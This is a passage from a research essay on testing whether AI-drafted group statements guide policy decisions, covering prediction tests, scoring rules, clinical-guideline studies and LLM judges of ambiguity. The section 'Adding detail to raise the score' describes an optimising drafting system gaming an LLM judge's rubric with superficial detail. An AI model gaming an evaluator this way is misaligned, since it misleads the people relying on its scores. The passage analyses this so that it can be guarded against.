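The spread also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on which cases are listed. The statement "Abolish the minimum wage" rules out every level from 50 to 67 percent of median earnings, so its spread is 0 if those levels are the only cases, even though a minister would know exactly what to do. The list therefore has to include abolition. A statement that clearly excludes one option out of 20 has a spread of only 0.19, even if the government was about to choose that option.

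## Testing whether the statement predicts participants' later answers

Readers can agree on what a statement recommends and still be wrong about what the group wants. Suppose ten readers of S all conclude that it rules out a permanent exemption for small firms, but four of the five participants would like one. An application test such as the one Dong and colleagues designed would find no ambiguity, but a prediction test would reveal the error because it compares the readers' verdicts with the participants' own answers.

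### Running the test

The test has five steps:

1. Someone outside the group writes a list of follow-up decisions and hides it from the participants and from whoever drafts the statement.
2. The group produces its statement.
3. Each participant privately answers the follow-up decisions.
4. A predictor, who can be a person or a language model, reads the statement without the opinions behind it and predicts the answers.
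5. The researcher counts the correct predictions and compares the total with the totals of predictors who read something else, or nothing.

The decisions should require participants to give something up. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft policies on behalf of simulated people in 1,000 deliberations. The drafts satisfied these people so easily that every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round, so the researchers switched to a task of dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for the others. Similarly, almost everyone would say yes if asked whether workers deserve a fair wage. Asking whether the wage should rise even if some cafés close is more likely to reveal differences between groups.

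### Choosing the comparisons

Like an application test, a prediction test needs a no-statement control. The control is even more important here because predictors are free to use everything they know about public opinion. For example, almost anyone could guess without S that a group will refuse to abolish the minimum wage.

Another predictor reads a statement by a different group that discussed the same question. If this predictor is as accurate as the one that reads S, then S conveys only what people who debate the minimum wage tend to want, and nothing specific to this group. The comparison is informative only if the list includes decisions on which groups differ.

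Giving a predictor the participants' original opinions instead of the statement is also useful for measuring how much information was lost in drafting. If the predictor gets nine out of ten answers right from the opinions but only six from the statement, a better draft could have given the minister more information. If the opinions also lead to only six correct predictions, the participants probably never wrote down what she needs to know, and redrafting won't help.

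A person can take part in only one of these conditions for each group, because she cannot forget S once she has read it. The researcher can use the same language model in every condition, because each run can start with a fresh context.

### The majority's choice and each person's choice

Predicting what most of the group will choose is a different task from predicting what each member will choose. Suppose the five members make ten yes-or-no decisions, splitting 3–2 on four, splitting 4–1 on another four, and agreeing on the other two. A predictor who gets every majority right scores 100 percent on the first task. If she predicts those same answers for every member, she gets only 38 of the 50 individual answers right, or 76 percent. No statement could raise this figure if she knows nothing else about the members and must answer yes or no.

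A minister who has to pick one policy mostly needs to know the majority's choice. She may also want predictions of individual participants' answers if she needs to know how much opposition to expect, and a statement that describes the minority's objections could help her make them.

### A worked example

Suppose the group answers ten follow-up decisions about the minimum wage, and a language model predicts the majority's answers under three conditions.

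| Decision | Majority's answer | No statement | With V | With S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the wage above half of median earnings? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raise it to at least 60 percent? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Complete the increase by 2029? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Exempt the smallest firms permanently? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exempt firms with 15 staff for two years? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
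| Set a lower rate for workers under 21? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Abolish the minimum wage? | No | No | No | No |
| Fine employers who underpay? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Let employers count tips towards the wage? | No | No | No | No |
| Cut the wage in a recession? | No | No | No | No |
| **Correct** | | **6** | **6** | **9** |

V changes none of the predictions. S corrects four of them. It also makes one correct prediction wrong, because the model treats "the minimum wage" as a single rate for all ages.

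A skill score expresses the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

skill = (accuracy with the statement − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

For S this is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75, and for V it is 0. The score is useful for comparing topics because nine correct predictions would be much less impressive on a topic where a predictor without a statement already gets eight.

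S does not settle the rate for young workers, so the model had to guess, and its guess was wrong. If predictors also mark which answers they derived from the text, the researcher can score those answers separately from the guesses.

Ten decisions are too few to be confident in the 0.75. If S had made one more error, the skill would be 0.5, and if the baseline had also made one fewer, it would be 0.33. S changed five predictions and improved four of them. If S were useless and each change were as likely to help as to hurt, at least four out of five would still help 19 percent of the time. With 40 decisions in the same proportions, S would improve 16 of 20 changed predictions, which would happen by luck less than 1 percent of the time. Related decisions, such as those on the level and the deadline, provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. A researcher needs many groups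 to show that a method of drafting works, because even 40 decisions by one group only show that S works.

The participants' own inconsistency also limits the score. In a group that splits 3–2, the majority reverses if one of its three members changes her mind. If the group answered the same ten decisions again two weeks later and the majority changed on one of them, even a predictor with a record of the first answers would get only nine right, so S's score may be as high as any predictor could achieve.

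A researcher can estimate this ceiling by asking participants about some decisions twice, but the ceiling can be higher than the rate at which the two answers match. Suppose a person's answer randomly differs from her settled view one time in ten. Her two answers then match 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a predictor who knew her settled view would be right 90 percent of the time.

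### Scoring probabilities

Accuracy doesn't distinguish a prediction made with 51 percent confidence from one made with 99 percent confidence. The Brier score takes confidence into account. The predictor gives a probability that each prediction is right, and the score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

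| Condition | Confidence in each answer | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 60% | 6 of 10 | 0.24 |
| With V | 90% | 6 of 10 | 0.33 |
| With S | 90% | 9 of 10 | 0.09 |

S reduces the score by 0.15 out of a possible 0.24, a skill of about 0.63. V produces a worse score than no statement at all. A predictor who reads "fair to workers" as an obvious call for higher wages becomes more confident without becoming more accurate, and a minister could make the same mistake. Accuracy doesn't measure this harm, because it is six out of ten both with V and with no statement.

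Probabilities also suit predictions about individuals. If the group is split 3–2 and nothing else is known about a member, the best forecast is a 60 percent chance that the member holds the majority view. A statement that reports the split can therefore improve the score.

Some decisions, such as budgets, have more than two possible answers. Anthis and colleagues measure the similarity between two budget allocations as 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the group would divide the money for enforcing the minimum wage 50–20–20–10 among four purposes, and a predictor who has the statement predicts 40–30–20–10. Her similarity is 90. An equal split would already get 75, so her skill is (90 − 75) / (100 − 75), or 0.6.

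### Four possible results

Combining the prediction test with an application test distinguishes four results. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Result | Verdicts that readers derive from the text | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding and faithful | Mostly the same | 6 | 9 |
| Guiding but unfaithful | Mostly the same | 6 | 3 |
| Vague, but the answers are easy to guess | Divided or undecided | 9 | 9 |
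| Neither guiding nor predictive | Divided or undecided | 6 | 6 |

A guiding but unfaithful statement can do more damage than a vague one, because it leads the minister to confidently choose policies the group doesn't want. Its skill in this example is −0.75. A drafter could produce such a statement by adding details without the group's consent (see "Whether statements that guide action lose endorsement"). If only some of the details are wrong, the gains and losses may cancel out, leaving the skill close to 0, as it is for V. The application test then distinguishes the two statements, since readers agree on what the unfaithful one recommends.

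A vague statement with nine correct predictions looks as good as S until the researcher sees that the predictor without a statement also got nine. To fix this, she should replace the easy decisions with ones on which earlier groups have differed. She should not just drop the decisions that the no-statement predictor got right, because that predictor would then score zero on the rest, and any statement that made the predictions more random would seem to help.

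### People who agree on principles and reject their applications

No recent preprint appears to include the full test on AI-written group statements. Low and colleagues, for example, use LLM judges instead of participants' answers about follow-up decisions. Other studies include parts of the test.

The oldest of these tests used principles that nearly everybody endorsed, rather than a statement written by a group. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, interviewed a random sample of one percent of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They asked about five general principles, for example that public officials should be chosen by majority vote and that the minority should be free to criticize majority decisions. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent of the voters agreed with each principle.

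The researchers then asked about ten specific propositions whose answers, in their view, followed from the principles. Agreement did not reach 90 percent on any of them. A majority rejected the derived answer on four propositions in Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee, so someone who predicted the majority's answers from the principles would have been right half the time overall, no better than chance.

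At least one of the principles was clear enough that vagueness doesn't explain why participants' answers departed from it. If "every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy", then citizens who pay no tax should be able to vote in a local referendum on spending taxes. Even among the highly educated, who gave the derived answers most often, 75.8 percent in Ann Arbor and 81.5 percent in Tallahassee wanted to restrict that vote to taxpayers. A reader can derive an answer from the principle, but that answer doesn't match what these voters believe about referendums. They had probably endorsed the principle without thinking of the exceptions they would want.

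Other derivations are more doubtful. Prothro and Grigg infer from the same principle that a medical association may try to get doctors to vote as a bloc. A reader could object that a bloc gives doctors more than an equal chance. Prothro and Grigg derived all ten answers themselves, so some of the failed predictions may be due to their reading of the principles. Independent readers could have checked this.

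The voters' answers are also an imperfect guide to how they would act. In Tallahassee, 42 percent said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, yet a Black candidate had campaigned for the office a few months earlier and white residents had not tried to obstruct him. A group's answers to follow-up decisions likewise show what its members say they want, which may not predict what they would resist in practice.

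When members reject a decision that clearly follows from their statement, the researcher can show them the conflict and ask whether they would change the statement or their answer. Some may want to add an exception to the statement, and others may decide their answer was hasty.

### Predicting choices from written principles

Research on language models comes closer to the full design. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) try to summarise people's choices as a short list of principles, which they call a constitution. The choices come from annotators who picked the better of two chatbot responses. A language model proposes principles that could explain these choices, such as preferring the more polite response. The system removes near-duplicates, tests the remaining principles on the choices and keeps those that help predict them. The researchers then compare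 how well a model predicts choices that weren't used to write the constitution, with and without the constitution.

On a set of general instructions to chatbots, the constitution did not clearly improve the model's predictions, because the model's default choices already matched the annotators', which made their answers easy to guess. The researchers then reversed all the annotations, so that the less popular response counted as the preferred one. They used 324 choices to write the constitution and another 324 to test it. The model was right 34 percent of the time without a constitution and 61 percent of the time with one. Written principles can therefore convey preferences that differ from the predictor's own.

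The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The skill is 0.41 compared with the model's 34 percent accuracy without a constitution, but 0.22 compared with a coin toss. Reversing every choice the model made without one would give about 66 percent accuracy, which is better than using the constitution. If a no-statement predictor does worse than chance, a coin toss is a fairer baseline.

The result also depends on the predictor. In a smaller version of the experiment, GPT-4o followed the reversed principles fairly well, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. A poor result can therefore come from the predictor rather than the statement. To rule this out, a researcher could first give the predictor an invented statement that explicitly gives the answer to every decision, and check that it gets every decision right.

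*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of predicting choices from the same constitution, using six models and three sets of choices. In the first, a model read all 30 principles together and picked a response. In the second, it applied each principle separately, and the majority of the relevant principles determined the choice. The first method correctly predicted 64.5 percent of new choices on average, and the second 60.7 percent. The two methods picked the same response in only 73.4 percent of pairs, which is a kappa of about 0.47, given that they would agree half the time by chance.

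Conflicts between principles explain part of the disagreement, but models also disagreed about single principles. When two different models both judged a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72 percent of the time. One model that judged the same pairs repeatedly agreed with itself 80.5 percent of the time, so random variation explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Filtering and rewriting the principles raised the agreement between the two methods to 78.4 percent and nearly closed the gap in accuracy. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with whoever applies it. Likewise, a skill of 0.75 in a prediction test describes how well one particular predictor does with S, and a minister might do better or worse.

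They also found that very different constitutions can predict equally well. Two models wrote constitutions from the same conversations. One constitution emphasised sympathy for the user and staying in character, while the other favoured inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice. The constitutions predicted 65.7 and 66.0 percent of new choices. Similarly, two statements about the minimum wage could predict ten decisions equally well but recommend opposite choices on the eleventh.

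These studies don't address the hardest part of the problem for group statements. Their constitutions were written from choices to predict more choices of the same kind. A group statement is written from opinions and needs the group's endorsement, and the follow-up decisions may concern matters that no member mentioned.

### Predicting people instead of groups

Other researchers predict political choices, but from information about each person. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used data from an online experiment on Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In it, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programs of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on half of the participants, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from personal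 details such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 76.7 percent of the time.

The baseline assumes people always choose the policies of the candidate on their own side. The models beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. But the same 67 policies appear in both halves of the data, so a model could do well partly by learning which policies are popular with everyone. Comparing the models with a baseline that always picks the more popular policy would show how much the personal details improve the predictions.

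Gudiño and colleagues also predicted the results for the whole group, measured by how often each policy won. The choices of a random 5 percent of participants accounted for only about 30 percent of the variation in these results, but adding a model's predicted choices for other people raised this to about 75 percent. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, so a model can predict a group well without predicting its members equally well. The researchers estimate that the group results were about 95 percent reliable, so inconsistency in them limited the models' accuracy very little. A later chapter, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), reports the experiment with the same six models. All six are now old, so current models might do better.

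Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used data from the Habermas Machine to train models to write the critique each participant would make of a draft statement, given the question, the draft and the participant's own opinion. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model wrote only that it agreed with the draft, while the larger one included this worry. When the researchers replaced a whole group's critiques with ones written by the trained models, the revised statements had nearly the same predicted approval as those based on the participants' own critiques. Another model made these predictions, so it isn't certain that the participants themselves would have liked the statements equally well.

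*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) includes a prompt for a task that is more like a follow-up decision. A language model reads what a participant has said and predicts, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much she would agree with a particular recommendation.

All three methods resemble the comparison with raw opinions more than the prediction test itself, because the predictor has information about the individual. A group statement contains much less information about any one member, and if it is a compromise, it may not match anyone's opinion exactly. The 76.7 percent in Brazil is therefore weak evidence of how well a predictor would do with S.

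### Leakage, order effects and changes of mind

Information about the answers can leak into the test. If the drafter knows the list contains a question about workers under 21, she can add a sentence about them, and the statement will seem more useful than it would be for decisions nobody foresaw. Leakage also occurs when researchers test a text on the data they used to write it. Clifford and colleagues selected their principles to work well under the majority rule, and that rule predicted 69.5 percent of the choices used for the selection but 60.7 percent of new ones.

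If the researcher trains a predictor, the training data should not include other groups' answers to the same questions. Jarrett and colleagues split their data so that no participant or question appeared in both the training set and the test set. An off-the-shelf model's training data may also include published sessions. The no-statement predictor would then be misleadingly accurate, leaving little room for S to improve its predictions, so testing on new groups is safer than testing on published ones.

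The order of the questions can influence participants' answers. Participants who have just considered whether cafés would close may be more cautious about the level of the wage, so each participant should get the decisions in a random order. Language models are also sensitive to the order of the options. Gudiño and colleagues report that swapping two options could change a model's prediction, with consistency below 70 percent in some cases, and that models without extra training always chose the first option. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the probabilities.

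Deciding when the participants should answer is harder. If they answer before the session, the questions may influence what they write, and they may change their minds during the discussion, as many did in the Habermas Machine study. In a study by Anthis and colleagues, the 746 human participants also changed their policy views, and changed them more when they took part in the discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them. But if the participants answer after reading the final statement, they may simply repeat it. A member who had no particular level in mind might choose two-thirds because she has just read it in S, and the prediction would then be correct only because S had persuaded her.

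One solution is to have half of the groups answer just before they see the final statement and the other half just after. If S-like statements predict answers well only for the groups that answer after seeing them, the statements influence their readers more than they represent them. A minister may still find such a statement useful if the members hold the same views a month later, so it makes sense to ask them again then.

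## Whether ratings foretell what readers do

A rater who gives S a 4 is predicting that a minister could use it to make a decision. To check such predictions, researchers need both the raters' scores and a record of what people did with the same text. Medicine has long had both, because researchers can rate a guideline's recommendations and then look at how doctors treat their patients.

### Vague recommendations in Dutch general practice

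Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues (1998), in *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice*, studied 47 recommendations from ten national guidelines for Dutch general practitioners, on conditions such as acne, sore throats and high blood pressure. Four of the researchers independently judged whether each recommendation had certain attributes, such as being vague or controversial. For three months, 61 doctors filled in a form after every consultation that one of the guidelines covered, which gave the researchers 12,880 decisions to compare with the recommendations.

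| Attribute of the recommendation | Followed if it has the attribute | Followed if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and not specific | 36% | 67% |
| Controversial | 35% | 68% |
| Requires a change of routine | 44% | 67% |
| Based on research evidence | 71% | 57% |

Doctors followed the clear recommendations nearly twice as often as the vague ones. Kappa between pairs of raters averaged only 0.46, so the researchers accepted a rating only when three of the four raters agreed, which happened 87 percent of the time, and settled the rest in a meeting. They dropped one attribute, whether a recommendation rests on convincing arguments from clinical experience, because each of them had interpreted it differently. Pooled ratings can therefore be associated with a large difference in behaviour even when individual raters often disagree.

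The researchers recorded what doctors did without controlling which recommendations they received, so the study cannot show that vagueness caused the difference. A committee may write vaguely when the evidence is weak or its members cannot agree, and doctors might ignore such advice however it was worded. A regression analysis suggested that vagueness, controversy and changes of routine had mostly separate effects, but together they explained only 17 percent of the variation in compliance. The analysis also could not adjust for anything the researchers had not measured. Grol and colleagues say that causal conclusions would require controlled trials.

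The number of decisions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because vagueness varies between recommendations and there were only 47 recommendations. If one vague recommendation concerned a very common complaint and doctors disliked it for some other reason, it could lower the 36 percent figure considerably.

Compliance is not quite the same as guidance either. A doctor can understand a recommendation and still reject it, which may be why controversial recommendations did as badly as vague ones. A doctor may also follow a vague recommendation as she understands it, but be counted as disobeying because the researchers read it differently. This would make vagueness seem to reduce her willingness to comply more than it does. It would still support the ratings, though, since a recommendation that doctors and researchers read differently is a poor guide.

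### Whether vague guidance can do harm

An experiment can change a guideline's wording and keep everything else the same. In *Are nonspecific practice guidelines potentially harmful?*, Shekelle, Kravitz and colleagues (2000) designed a randomised trial to compare how specific and nonspecific guidelines for low back pain affect physicians' ordering of electrodiagnostic tests, which measure the electrical activity of nerves and muscles. They drew on a national random sample of 900 US physicians and used 12 written cases. Random assignment should make the physicians' habits similar in each group, and everyone judges the same patients.

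The title raises the possibility that a vague guideline might be worse than none, which cannot be tested with the Dutch data. A physician who reads only that a test is sometimes useful may start to doubt her own good judgment about when to order it. To distinguish a harmful guideline from a useless one, a study needs a group that receives no guideline, like the no-statement control in a prediction test. It also needs to count tests separately for patients who need them and patients who don't. Otherwise, a guideline that discourages necessary tests and encourages unnecessary ones could leave the total number of tests unchanged and appear harmless.

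The same design would work for group statements, although answers to written cases are self-reported, and an official may decide differently when a real café is about to close.

Few researchers have compared the features of guidelines with what doctors do. *How can we improve guideline use?*, a review of the features that may encourage doctors to use guidelines, found only 18 eligible studies among 1,348 search results. Eleven gathered opinions through surveys, expert panels, interviews or focus groups, while one was a randomised trial and one was observational. Most of the evidence therefore concerned what people thought would make a guideline useful, which is closer to a rating than to a test.

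Clinicians' opinions about what makes doctors use a guideline can be wrong. Grice, Lord and colleagues, in *Attributes of clinical guidelines and association with uptake*, a systematic review presented at a conference, found nine studies that tested whether features of a guideline influenced its use and 119 that only discussed the question. Clinicians expected doctors to use concise, specific recommendations more, and the tests supported this. Clinicians also overwhelmingly wanted guidelines to be flexible enough for individual patients, but flexibility had no effect on use. The most important factors were whether a recommendation fitted existing practice and whether doctors could follow it without new skills or routines.

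Uptake therefore depends partly on what readers were already doing or willing to do. An application test avoids this problem by having readers say what the text recommends.

### Asking a language model how ambiguous a text is

Dong and colleagues compared ratings with an application test. Their campus speech study had given each of 20 policies a human DELTA score, which measures how much readers disagree about what the policy permits. They checked whether quicker methods would rank the policies in the same order as those scores.

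One method averaged the concreteness ratings of a policy's words, using the dictionary of 40,000 rated words. These averages had little relationship with the human scores.

Another approach was to have three LLM judges, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, rate each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7 and to average their scores. The judges saw only the policy text, not cases or descriptions of readers. Their ratings did somewhat better than the dictionary, but the correlation was weak, far below the simulated readers' 0.48.

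The researchers also gave the judges a longer prompt that explained the idea behind DELTA. In it, they asked the judges to imagine concrete situations and rate how much people with different values would disagree about them. They also warned that a text can sound precise and still be ambiguous. Their example was a rule that all new commercial developments must reach net-zero carbon emissions from the date of completion. Readers could disagree about whether a developer may buy carbon offsets abroad, or whether a building with shops below and flats above counts as commercial. The prompt gave this rule a 6 and gave a 1 to a rule raising the retirement age from 66 to 68 for everyone, starting in 2028. Even with this prompt, the judges performed poorly compared with the simulated readers.

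Dong and colleagues conclude that a judge who reasons about disagreement in the abstract cannot replace cases and readers. They suspect that direct ratings depend too much on apparent vagueness and rhetorical style. This is plausible, but the weak correlation has two other possible explanations.

The first is that the shorter rubric suits a different kind of text. Its levels measure whether a group's opinion statement takes a definite stance or hedges between views. A campus policy can take a definite stance against speech that "undermines the dignity" of others, and a judge who follows the rubric might give it a good score. A rubric about applying rules might have done better.

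The other possible reason is that a platitude can get a perfect DELTA score. A judge who calls the university's "commitment to truth" extremely vague may disagree with the human scores, but is right that the policy gives an administrator no guidance. Some of the judges' apparent errors could be like this. Comparing the ratings with both the DELTA score and the spread of verdicts between cases would show how many.

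The sample is also small. If we treat the 20 policies as a sample of all the policies a university could write, even the simulated readers' correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.76. The confidence intervals Dong and colleagues publish don't include the uncertainty from the choice of policies, because they reflect only the variation among the human readers.

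### Texts that sound vaguer or clearer than they are

To separate how a text sounds from how people apply it, Dong and colleagues wrote a set of policies in which the two are opposed. They modelled the set on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Each policy states an aspiration for the country's head of state, and readers decide whether proposed constitutional arrangements are consistent with it.

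The construction starts with two groups of readers who interpret a political term differently, each for good reasons. The researchers then look for one feature of the cases that both groups recognise in the same way and another that they disagree about. One policy depends on the agreed feature and uses loose, rhetorical language, while the other depends on the disputed feature and uses administrative language, such as numbered criteria, named harms or outcomes that sound measurable.

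An invented pair of statements on the minimum wage shows how this works:

- The "respect" statement: "A day's work deserves the same respect from one end of the country to the other."
- The "commission" statement: "By 1 July each year, the wages commission must set a minimum wage that protects low-paid workers."

Suppose a trade unionist and a café owner both take the first statement to mean that the minimum wage should be the same in every region. They disagree about the second, because the unionist thinks higher pay protects workers, while the café owner thinks workers need protection from losing their jobs. Each says which of four proposals are consistent with the statements.

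| Proposal | Respect: unionist | Respect: café owner | Commission: unionist | Commission: café owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the wage, with one national rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raise the wage, with regional rates | No | No | Yes | No |
| No increase, with one national rate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No increase, with regional rates | No | No | No | Yes |

The respect statement has a DELTA score of 0, and the commission statement has a 1, the worst possible. Both readers of the respect statement accept two of the proposals and reject the other two, so its 0 does not come from a platitude that permits everything. On the Habermolt rubric, the respect statement would get a 1. The commission statement could get a 4 from a rater who notices the actor, the duty and the deadline but overlooks the word "protects".

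Dong and colleagues expanded their example to 20 policies, ten of each type, with 32 cases and 30 simulated readers. The ten consensus policies were the ten least ambiguous by DELTA score. The LLM judges ranked the policies in nearly the reverse order with both prompts, including the one that warned them about terms with contested meanings. A group that chose a draft using the judges' ratings would have picked the type that divides readers.

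The researchers acknowledge that they built the set to expose this weakness, and they do not claim that their own method would work on a set designed to make it fail. The reversal shows how badly ratings can fail, but not how often. On the ordinary campus policies, the judges' ambiguity ratings were only weakly related to the human scores, but they did not reverse the order.

The comparison also favours the simulated readers. The researchers wrote into each reader's description how such a person interprets the contested terms, then asked a model to answer as that person, so it is not surprising that the simulated readers split over those terms. The judges did not have these descriptions. A fairer comparison would tell the judges which groups will apply the policy and how each group thinks. If the judges' ratings then improved, the main problem would have been missing information about the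 readers, which anyone who runs a rating can supply. An even better test would use real Australians, since some of them might read the rhetorical policies in ways nobody had planned.

### Prediction-market contracts that end in disputes

Ratings did better in a study of prediction markets, where people bet on future events such as elections. Each contract comes with rules for deciding who has won, and traders can dispute the decision. In *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (2026), a Free Systems newsletter post, Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal test whether the clarity of these rules predicts disputes.

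The researchers collected the rules of 10,000 contracts from the markets Kalshi and Polymarket, focusing on Polymarket because its disputes are easier to identify. They used the language model Claude to help write a rubric of ten common flaws, such as failing to name a source that will settle the question. GPT-4.1 scored each contract on every flaw from 0 (no concern) to 3 (severe ambiguity). The researchers then trained a statistical model on these scores to predict which contracts traders had disputed, and tested it on contracts left out of the training data.

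The model reached an AUC (area under the curve) of roughly 0.75, a figure that Dong and colleagues cite in their own paper. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen disputed contract a higher risk than a randomly chosen undisputed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, so the model is about halfway between them.

Most of a model's warnings can be false even if its AUC is 0.75. Suppose that traders dispute 20 of 1,000 contracts. A model with this AUC could flag 11 of those 20 but also 196 of the other 980, so only about one warning in 19 would be followed by a dispute. The warnings would still be useful to somebody who can reread 207 contracts but not 1,000. When Hall and Paschal graded the contracts by predicted risk, those graded CCC were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those graded A.

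The three flaws that best predicted disputes were a vaguely defined core question, uncertainty about which person or organisation counts, and the lack of a named source. All three concern the term that decides the outcome, whereas the Habermolt rubric also gives credit for details, such as an annual audit, that may be unrelated to that term.

There are other reasons these ratings might succeed where the judges of campus policies failed. The researchers knew which contracts had led to disputes, so their model could learn how much weight to give each flaw. They also had thousands of texts of the same type. Contract rules all do the same job, so the ways they go wrong are easier to list than those of statements on topics as different as prisons and childcare.

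Hall and Paschal also revised their instructions. An early version listed examples of reliable sources, such as the US central bank and the football federation FIFA, but the grader then failed to recognise similar institutions in other fields, so they replaced the examples with general descriptions. With the Habermolt rubric, however, adding descriptions and examples helped one of the judges. Whether examples help probably depends on how closely they resemble the texts the judge will see.

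The researchers note that GPT-4.1's training data may have included some of the disputes, which would make its scores look more predictive than they are. They plan to rule this out by scoring contracts on events that have not happened yet. They also note that some events may be hard to describe and likely to cause arguments however the contract is worded, so a better text would not necessarily have prevented the dispute. The same problem arose with the Dutch guidelines. This problem hardly matters if the scores are only used to identify risky texts, but a group that rewrites its statement to improve the score is relying on the wording itself to prevent disputes.

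### When a rating can replace a test

Ratings and application tests miss different problems. A rater easily sees that V names no action, but a test may give a platitude a perfect score. Raters may also be too impressed by the deadline to notice that readers disagree about "protects", which a test reveals. It therefore makes sense to use a rating first to discard drafts that contain no recommendation, and then to test the rest.

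A group with hundreds of drafts may not be able to test them all. It could rate every draft and run an application test on 30 chosen from across the range of scores. If the ratings and the test rank those 30 in much the same order, the group can use ratings alone for the rest. A sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate, because an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true one between about 0.2 and 0.7. The group should repeat the check when the topic or the drafting method changes, since ratings that work for wage policy may fail for campus speech.

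Ratings are least useful for choosing between two drafts that are similarly specific. Both will name an actor and a deadline, and the difference may depend on a single word. Sometimes even an expert cannot see the problem in the text. Hall and Paschal describe an 1863 contract for cotton that would arrive from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay that season, one in October and one in December, and the buyer meant one while the seller meant the other. A rater would have praised the contract for naming the ship, and only someone who tried to match the name to the actual ships would have discovered that there were two.

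### Adding detail to raise the score

Ratings become less trustworthy once a writer or a model tries to raise them. Suppose a drafting system produces many versions of V and keeps the one an LLM judge scores highest. It might end up with this: "By 1 March 2028, Parliament must pass a law that guarantees fair and affordable wages, and an independent body must audit compliance every year." The new version has an actor, a duty, a deadline and a means of enforcement. A rater who checks for these could raise the score from 1 to 4. But "fair" and "affordable" are still undefined, and the sentence settles none of the three follow-up decisions about the minimum wage.

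This can happen without anyone intending it. Actors and deadlines are easy to add, and few members will object to them, because they don't resolve the disputed question. Agreeing on a definition of "fair" is much harder. A system that rewards both endorsement and a high rating therefore favours the sentence above over S. Someone who wanted to game a rubric could use almost the same method that Dong and colleagues used to write their misleadingly concrete policies.

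The annual audit makes matters worse, because an auditor will have to resolve the group's disagreement about what "fair" means before she can say whether anyone complied. The longer version also gives a minister the impression that the group has settled the question, whereas she can see from V that the group left it open.

One protection is to score a statement by its weakest important term instead of adding up its good features. Hall and Paschal did something like this when their grader was too lenient with contracts that could be settled by "a census of credible reporting". They told it to judge each contract by the least reliable method of settlement the rules allowed. A rater of group statements could likewise first identify the term on which the members disagreed, and give the statement at most a 2 if it doesn't define that term, even if it includes deadlines and audits.

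Raters can also cross out the actor, the date and the enforcement and look at what is left. The longer version of V is reduced to the claim that wages should be fair and affordable. S still has a wage of two-thirds of median earnings and an exemption for small firms.

A strong optimiser may learn to get past these checks too, for instance by defining "fair" as "in line with reasonable expectations". The group should therefore prevent the optimiser from accessing the final test. If the drafting system works with an LLM judge, different people should write the cases, human readers should decide them, and the system should not see the cases or the decisions until the draft is final.

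## Whether statements that guide action lose endorsement

A trade unionist and a café owner would probably not both sign S, because it sets a definite wage, but both can sign V, each expecting the government to apply it as she prefers. If groups usually reach agreement this way, statements that guide decisions better will tend to have less support.

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues report from experience that people on different sides agree more easily on anodyne or abstract statements than on concrete ones. They worry that choosing statements by agreement makes it harder to find common ground concrete enough for, say, a peace agreement. Similarly, in Prothro and Grigg's survey, nearly all voters endorsed the general principles of democracy, but far fewer endorsed the applications.

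Agreement on an ambiguous statement only postpones the dispute. Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by barely a percentage point, and Dong and colleagues note that its wording left doubt about what a Yes vote would have authorised. If Yes had won, politicians would have had to argue about what the voters had agreed to. Canada's Clarity Act now lets the House of Commons judge before a referendum whether the proposed question is clear enough.

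### Agreeing on a decision without agreeing on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements that leave such questions open "incompletely theorized". Sunstein (2007) describes two kinds in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*. People can agree on an abstract formulation, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about what it requires, or they can agree on a particular practice but disagree about why it is right. He thinks constitution-makers need the first kind, while people who live under an existing constitution need the second.

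V is an agreement of the first kind, and the argument that vagueness wins support is about such agreements. But Sunstein (1995), who set out the idea in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, emphasises the second kind. He argues that when people in a legal dispute disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular and settle the case with a modest explanation, without resolving the fundamental principle.

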